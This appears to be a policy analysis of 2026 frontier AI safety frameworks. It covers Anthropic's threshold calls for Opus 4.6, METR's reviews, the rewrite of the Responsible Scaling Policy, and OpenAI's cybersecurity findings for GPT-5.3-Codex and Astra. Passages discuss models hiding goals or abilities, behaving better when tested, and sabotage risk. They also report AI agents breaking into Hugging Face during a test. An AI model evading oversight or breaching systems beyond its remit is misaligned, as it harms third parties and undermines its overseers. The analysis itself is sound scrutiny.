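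The staff did have good reasons to doubt that Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague. They reported that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans and chose poor solutions, although it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some human help. Anthropic also looked at how employees used the model and found many real tasks that it had failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward. Such failures are better evidence than a staff poll for a threshold that requires *full* automation.

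Anthropic still said it was in a "gray zone", where the distance to the threshold was unclear, and called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also disclosed that its teams, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford objected to this and found the justification for the ruling flimsy. In a companion post, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 but thought the process was breaking down and was unlikely to be reliable for a future Opus 5.

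### A biology test with a new passing mark

Anthropic was also finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its higher threshold for biological weapons, which concerns help to state programs. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise used a model to help write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had set an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model had to help people avoid many more mistakes to trigger the warning. Anthropic made the change after consulting experts, saying the new figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

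People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model was below the threshold by either standard. Anthropic published the old and new figures and the result, so readers can confirm that the change did not decide the outcome. It had published nothing comparable when it narrowed its security standard just before releasing Opus 4. The new figure may still matter a great deal for later models, because people using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, close to the old warning level. Opus 4.6 may have done worse than Opus 4.5 because its users had three days for the task instead of four.

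In a second trial, with twenty molecular biologists, Anthropic decided in advance to treat the result as an alarm only if those using the model did significantly better than those with just the internet and some of them also fully succeeded. The group using the model scored about twice as high, but the graders didn't think any single plan was likely to work. Setting the bar beforehand was good practice, but demanding statistical significance from twenty people goes back to requiring proof of danger, when Anthropic's policy was supposed to require proof of safety.

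### Writing the safety case without declaring the threshold crossed

If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security and the written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Both models already had ASL-3 security. Anthropic had already published one such case as practice, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It did not write a full case for Opus 4.5 and said only that it strongly believed it could make one at least as good as the pilot report. It promised to write one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that it could follow its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

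Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Opus 4.6 appeared on 10 February, shortly after the model's release. That day, Anthropic wrote in its policy log that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This was a sensible response to doubt. A company that has to write the safety case anyway gains little by arguing that its model is not quite capable enough to need one. An assessment of whether a model might sabotage its developer's work is also more useful than further argument about junior researchers.

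But declaring a threshold crossed also has a public purpose, because governments and rivals learn from it that AI has reached a level its developer once singled out as dangerous. Anthropic put in place the safeguards for a crossed threshold while maintaining that its model had not crossed it. Under Anthropic's policy, a model it could not show to be below a threshold should count as above it, and the company had applied this rule to Opus 4 and biological weapons nine months earlier. It is hard to see why a "gray zone" did not call for the same treatment.

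The approach was also practical because AI R&D-4 required little more than a document. The next threshold, for dramatically accelerating AI progress, required security against state-backed thieves, so Anthropic could not have met that requirement as a precaution by writing a report.

The safety case still required Anthropic to judge what its model could do. Two of its premises are that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests and that it has limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. Those premises would also be harder to defend for a model capable enough to make the AI R&D-4 decision difficult.

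METR, the private evaluator, read an unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). Its main worry was that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognized a test. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

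### METR rejects the argument and accepts the conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its first periodic assessment of all its models, also came out in February. One section concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low, because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating the work in any key field. Full automation is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. The main evidence, though, was the same survey of sixteen employees.

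METR began reviewing this section on 6 March and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons. The most damaging is that employees could choose no answer more reassuring than "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would therefore all have chosen "Unlikely", giving Anthropic a unanimous result.

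METR also thought the wording might have nudged people toward that answer. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that it was a main input to the decision on the threshold, and the table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered it a minor problem that Anthropic had followed up only with the five respondents whose answers were worrying. It had seen only summaries of those conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR, which had run controlled experiments on software developers' productivity, was more doubtful that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

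Two other objections would stand even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic assumed without argument that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, such as biology. It also treated the absence of full automation as enough to show low risk. METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI carried out all the experiments and humans only chose the direction. METR later tried to measure such acceleration itself.

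Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there was no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

Months of harmless public use are reassuring about Opus 4.6 but not about the method, because a company can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. A threshold is supposed to give a warning before release, when Anthropic had the survey, its internal data and a set of tests that no longer ruled anything out.

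METR could find these faults because Anthropic showed it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, none of which was public. Readers of the published documents could already tell that five people had first given worrying answers, and that the question was whether the chance of replacement was over 50%. But only someone with the questionnaire could know that its most reassuring answer was "Unlikely".

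Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and, while the process was a pilot, veto its publication. METR reports that there were no redactions, and it hopes to end the general veto. But Anthropic let METR announce that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published.

The review led to two planned corrections. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it told METR that one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR said Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The *Risk Report* had also omitted that the survey asked employees to imagine only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. This made the result sound stronger, because a model that needs more than modest help might still become a replacement. METR expected Anthropic to make both corrections and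 prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. Neither correction addressed the larger problems. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

### When a published promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine a developer for violating its own framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law also forbids companies to mislead people about whether they are complying. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

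The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They promise to write a safety framework, follow it, and record how and why they change it. They also give the framework to the EU's AI Office, a regulator.

Schelling thought a promise needs someone other than the promiser who can insist on it, and these rules provide that. But they leave what is promised largely to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Under the 30-day rule, a company could also loosen a threshold, release a model and explain itself afterwards.

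The duty to justify changes applies to the text of a framework. It probably would not cover Anthropic's switch from test scores to a survey as the evidence behind AI R&D-4, because the threshold's wording stayed the same. The company also wrote in its *Risk Report* that it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The promises a court would enforce may therefore differ from the company's best-known ones.

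### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one sentence

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It had passed the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's main tests: solving professional hacking challenges, reliably exploiting flaws in web applications, and carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI did not think this proved the model was High, since real targets are better defended, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. When Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's tests that same month, Anthropic instead looked for other evidence that the model was below the threshold.

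Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards OpenAI announced included automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. These safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required protection against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, hid its abilities or sabotaged safety research. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put such protection in place before the release, and accused the company of breaking SB 53.

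OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

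The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI handled doubt about hacking and autonomy differently. It treated the model as dangerous because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but when it could not definitively measure autonomy, it accepted the lack of a demonstration as good enough. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy as well, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

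The Midas Project made its complaint within days, without access to the model or any confidential results. It needed only OpenAI's framework, which specified what must follow from a High rating, and the system card, which reported one. Publishing thresholds in advance makes this kind of outside check possible. But the group could not settle the dispute, because the outcome depended on what OpenAI had meant by its rule and how its experts viewed the model's autonomy. California's attorney general could demand such evidence, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard, this time for models it was using on a large scale inside the company.

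## February to July 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This promise, at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. On 24 February, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still lists dangerous capabilities and the strict safeguards each one calls for, but those safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

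### Old and new rules side by side

Version 3.0 has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

The two lists differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither a team working for a major state nor the developer's own employees, up to the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete some ambitious research projects on security, log and analyze all its important development work, test its models and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish the results. It could do all of this and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model.

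Anthropic's own commitments nearly match its recommendations for the industry on models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects these to meet the recommendation.

The five questions to ask of a threshold bring out the other differences.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
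|---|---|---|
| What ability does Anthropic name? | Helping amateurs or moderately resourced states make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating a junior AI researcher's job; dramatically accelerating AI progress | Helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons; helping expert teams make ones far worse than COVID-19; being in a position to carry out disastrous sabotage; automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams |
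| How will Anthropic measure it? | No fixed tests, but a model counts as above a threshold if Anthropic cannot show that it is below | No fixed tests; Anthropic decides whether it believes a model has crossed |
| Who sees the evidence? | Executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; the public gets overviews | Most staff, the board and the trust see full risk reports; the public sees an edited version; outside reviewers see nearly everything, under certain conditions |
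| What must follow? | Stronger safeguards or a pause, unless a rival is crossing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic keeps its current protections, works toward public goals and reports the risk; it must delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Who may change the rule, and when? | The board, after consulting the trust, at any time, if Anthropic publishes the change by the day it takes effect | The same; Anthropic can also change its goals, and must report that it has |

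The public gains most on the third question and loses most on the fourth. The answer to the second question also became weaker, because Version 3.0 no longer has the rule that made doubt about Opus 4 enough to trigger new safeguards. Anthropic still says a developer should have to prove safety, but it now says this as part of its advice to the industry.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why. Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, and the promise to write a safety case for any model that crossed it. The timing looks suspicious, since only two weeks earlier Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. But it had just published a safety case for that model,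 so the change saved it no immediate work.

### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap to replace the pressure that came from its old promise. The roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behavior of its models. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", but it has to report whether it meets them. It also says it will try not to lower goals simply because it cannot reach them.

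Anthropic had met two of the goals by 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect. It had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on how to improve its safeguards by changing what data it keeps. The first goal was easy to meet because it only required launching the projects, which could still fail. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

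Anthropic also set a more demanding goal. It pays outsiders who find ways around its models' safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that would do this at least as well as all of them combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original deadline as 1 January 2027 and says the company was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those of outsiders who attacked its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

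Anyone can check that the company met its deadline, since it keeps the original wording online, but they have to take its word that the system found more than the outsiders did. A company that sets and grades its own goals can also look successful by choosing easy ones, so a list of completed goals is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. The old rule made a model's release depend on its safeguards, while the new one lets Anthropic release a model even after missing a goal, as long as it reports the miss.

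### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. System cards, by contrast, mostly describe one model at a time. In each report, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger that remains after safeguards, say which thresholds it believes it has crossed and whether it meets its own recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

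Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger because rivals have similar ones. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If Anthropic also thinks the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In 2023, METR had asked for similar openness from any company that proceeded because of its rivals.

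In its August 2026 report, Anthropic based its assessment of models that might pursue harmful goals on eight numbered claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This format makes the assessment easier to criticize, because a critic can point to the claim that fails rather than dispute a general impression of safety.

Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the practices it described earlier. In August it disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It also downgraded the verdict it had given in February. These classifiers are among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic still promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, so this was a lapse in one of its firmest commitments.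 Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it. The episode is good evidence that a risk report can include embarrassing failures, but only those the company has noticed.

Anthropic must submit a report to an outside reviewer only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the AI research threshold, and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. It sees nearly everything, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can stop the reviewer from revealing secrets but not from criticising. These terms are better than those METR had in its pilot review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

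However, Anthropic and its governing bodies decide whether the conditions for a review hold. The condition about removed material at least creates a useful incentive, because the company can avoid a review by publishing more. But the condition about capability gives the company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed the threshold.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

The remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix to version 3.0. It applies in two situations, both of which depend on Anthropic's rivals.

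The first is a clear lead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company three months ahead would therefore wait about three months at most, even if the problem took a year to fix.

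Anthropic would also delay if it had "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, could make a strong argument for safety, and its own protections were worse overall. It would wait until its protections were as good as theirs. Such evidence is hard to get for a whole industry. If there are four such competitors and Anthropic is 90% sure of each one, independently, it can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴).

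In the appendix, Anthropic also makes a weaker promise about ordinary improvements. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In such a race, the company can continue as long as it maintains its existing protections, pursues its goals and reports the risk.

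Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so it matters a lot which rule applies when evidence is missing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply strict safeguards unless it found that a rival was crossing the threshold without them. OpenAI's competitor clause also defaults to the stricter rule. Under version 3.0, Anthropic defaults to the weaker rule and has to do more only if it learns enough about its rivals. This change of baseline, as Williams and Freund describe it, may matter more than the conditions themselves.

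### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

This argument depends on how much a lone pause would increase the danger from rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models would add 5. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals carry on as before, the total falls from 7 points to 5. But if the pause puts a careless rival in the lead and raises the rivals' share to 8, the total rises to 8. A lone pause reduces the total only if it adds less than 2 points to the rivals' share.

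Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be negative. Williams and Freund think a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might prompt others to act. Anthropic writes that the scenario it fears "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its argument is a reasonable case against an unconditional promise to pause, but doesn't establish that a pause would usually backfire.

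Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

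In the new policy, Anthropic concluded that it could not say in much detail beforehand which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. The experience with biology supports this. Ambiguous results weakened Anthropic's case for asking others to act, but they are a poor reason to withdraw a promise about its own conduct. The old rule specified what Anthropic should do when it was unsure, and the company says it applied the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

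Anthropic also judged that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, wrote that SL5, the highest of its security levels for AI models, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. But Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4, one level lower, for its own two most demanding thresholds. The quotation therefore doesn't prove that the security Anthropic stopped promising was impossible.

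Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to achieve. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because a weakened definition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than a withdrawn promise.

The last reason is that milder consequences should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed one of the higher thresholds. Under the old policy, that admission could have forced the company to pause, so, as Williams and Freund explain, it had an incentive not to make it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met its AI research threshold, on the basis of the models it expected to build. That fits the argument, although Anthropic's models had also become much more capable by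 then. And if a company admits danger more readily because the admission requires less of it, it becomes more honest by giving up some protection.

### Had the promise ever bound Anthropic?

Critics could fairly reply that Anthropic already knew it had careless rivals when it made the promise. METR's original design included a clause about such rivals, and Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out using other companies' models to justify its own.

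Anthropic did learn that governments had not stepped in. It says it had expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, and had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. Instead, politicians came to put more weight on competitiveness and growth. Circumstances had changed, but Anthropic had not made its promise conditional on governments' help. The clause it added in 2024 was about competitors' conduct, and it was in a footnote that readers could easily have missed.

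Other people had meanwhile relied on the promise. Some critics of the rewrite said the promise had influenced their decisions about where to work. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks when they wrote their own rules. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. The harm is hard to estimate, since nobody has counted the people who would have acted differently. But this is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because Anthropic benefited from its promise early and withdrew it before keeping it required a sacrifice.

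Anthropic's policy did constrain it somewhat, so the harsher criticism that a commitment never constrained anything if the company drops it as soon as it becomes burdensome goes too far. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers and to treat safeguards as launch requirements, and the protections around Opus 4 used computing power and blocked some legitimate customer requests. The prospect of breaking its word, or at least appearing to, seems to have been enough to make the company do this work.

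Anthropic could bear these burdens, though. The promise to pause was meant for the case where safeguards were not ready and waiting would hurt, and Anthropic restructured the policy before its models reached the capabilities at which it expected this to happen. The old policy therefore worked decently as a way to get safeguards built on time, but it was never tested as a way to stop a company that had failed to build them. The critics are right that outsiders most needed the policy to stop such a company.

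### Open withdrawal or quiet breach

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the third option because they believe honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't follow.

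This is a persuasive case for withdrawing the promise openly rather than breaking it quietly. A government that knows a company won't pause alone can plan for that, instead of trusting a false promise and perhaps acting too late. But Anthropic can still justify a release by pointing to its rivals, so the temptation to understate danger remains. The main protection against abuse is that the board and the trust have to approve.

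Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise, such as holding back any highly capable model for 60 days while outsiders examined the evidence. It would have known beforehand the most it could lose from such a delay, which answers much of the objection to an open-ended pause. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would not have depended on rivals, such as minimum staffing or funding for the safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases a model above a certain capability.

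They think the main loss is a greater chance that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic reported that the danger was too high and went ahead anyway, it would attract less attention than if it broke a promise to pause. They worry less about this than others do because they never expected Anthropic to pause, and because the competitor clause had made the promise conditional. But that clause was added in October 2024, so the promise was close to unconditional for its first 13 months.

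They also fear that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without adding reports like its new ones. They point out that if only joint action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

On the other hand, Williams and Freund value the risk reports, mainly because the reports cover models that Anthropic uses internally, which can be dangerous before any release. They also like the concrete goals and note that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Williams and Freund conclude that the rewrite's effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

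Anthropic later moved in the direction they wanted on regulation. Its October roadmap included a plan to produce a policy framework by 15 January 2027 on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Four amendments in under five months

Anthropic had amended its original policy three times in 20 months. It amended the new one four times between April and July 2026, twice changing the definition of the AI research threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest.

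Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) added that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate because it could already pause without its policy saying so. Outsiders can't hold the company to this statement, because nothing Anthropic did could breach it.

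The same version changed the rules for reviewing risk reports inside the company. Version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses. The new version only requires Anthropic to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", with no requirement that it come from people who did not work on the report. The changelog mentions how the company uses internal feedback, but not that it dropped the requirement for separate reviewers.

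Version 3.2, from 29 April, strengthened outside review. Until then, Anthropic chose the reviewers after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must now approve the choice and can request a review of any risk report, even one that doesn't cover a highly capable model. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These changes take an important decision away from the executives whose work is under review. But the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, and a review it requests may be private.

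On 26 May, with version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the original text with the current text in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Before 26 May | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model? | "Threat actors", for example expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
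| What must the model do? | "Significantly help" them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment |
| How harmful is the weapon? | Potentially "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Potentially as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

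The new wording is more exact. The threshold now covers less harmful weapons, but a model must be able to replace the specialist to cross it. A model that could replace the specialist in designing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 crosses the new threshold but not the old one. If a model halves the team's work on a far worse weapon but leaves one step that only the specialist can do, it would probably have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one.

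Anthropic says the new text better tracks the danger it has in mind. It does not say in its changelog whether any of its models would have received a different verdict under the old text. It could have settled that question by publishing both verdicts, as it did when it changed the passing mark on a biology test for Opus 4.6. However, the company had less to gain from a convenient definition than it would have had a year earlier, because crossing this threshold now commits it to extending protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses of its models and to advising policymakers, but not to the much stronger security it recommends for the industry.

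Version 3.4 restricted who sees a complete risk report. Anthropic had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance, and in version 3.0 it had pointed to these employees as people who could object if the public version left out too much. Anthropic now chooses who sees the complete report but must choose at least 200 employees, which still leaves many people who could object. The others get a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that it was growing and that some material was too sensitive to share so widely.

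Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report, which the company says it was already doing. Anthropic may now divide a report among several outside reviewers, as long as every section goes to at least one of them. This lets specialists check the parts they understand best. But a reviewer who sees only the biology section can't tell whether it relies on an assumption that another section contradicts.

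### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it withdrew its promise, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it, he describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

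Anthropic did hold back a model from general release on its own, although some critics had taken the February rewrite to mean it never would. Amodei still considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a company that stops releasing models can keep training them and using them internally. Because the decision to withhold the model was voluntary, Anthropic can also decide for itself when its safety measures have caught up.

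## August and September 2026: OpenAI declares a Critical threshold met

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, a rule it had never had to apply. Within four weeks, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model.

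### Two ways to reach Critical

Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if either of these is true:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

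OpenAI worried that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The definition leaves some room for argument, since OpenAI put no number on "many" and experts can disagree about which systems are well defended. But OpenAI used the same definition in August 2026 as in April 2025, even though raising the threshold as Astra approached it would have been the simplest way to avoid an unwelcome finding.

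OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's conclusion to the night before the announcement, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had promised in its framework to publish results only for major releases, so its rules allowed it to wait until the launch. It also announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model.

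### One pause for an incident, another for the threshold

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to tighten security while it was deciding what to do about Astra.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior, on its newest models for two weeks. It mentioned both the incident and the evidence about Astra, so a reader could easily have concluded that the threshold had caused the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI explained that it had paused this training after the incident to secure the computers and networks it used.

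| What OpenAI did | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed this again case by case | Immediately after the incident | Incident |
| Paused some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's | For two weeks after the incident | Incident |
| Paused work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August | Threshold |
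| Extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | OpenAI cited both |

Almost any company would tighten its security after its models broke into another company's systems, with or without published thresholds. The two-week pause is therefore poor evidence that thresholds work. The steps OpenAI took because of the threshold were narrower, but they did slow the company down. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

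OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. It did not say how much of this was due to the threshold, or when it would otherwise have released Astra.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the threshold had been met. It published more of its evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI relied on automated tests, trials supervised by its own experts, and tests by an outside company.

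In one automated test, models had to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected it remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

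The expert trials came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of the core of an operating system, along with standard research tools, and told it to break into them. Experts monitored the trials for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary account into one with full control within 12 hours.

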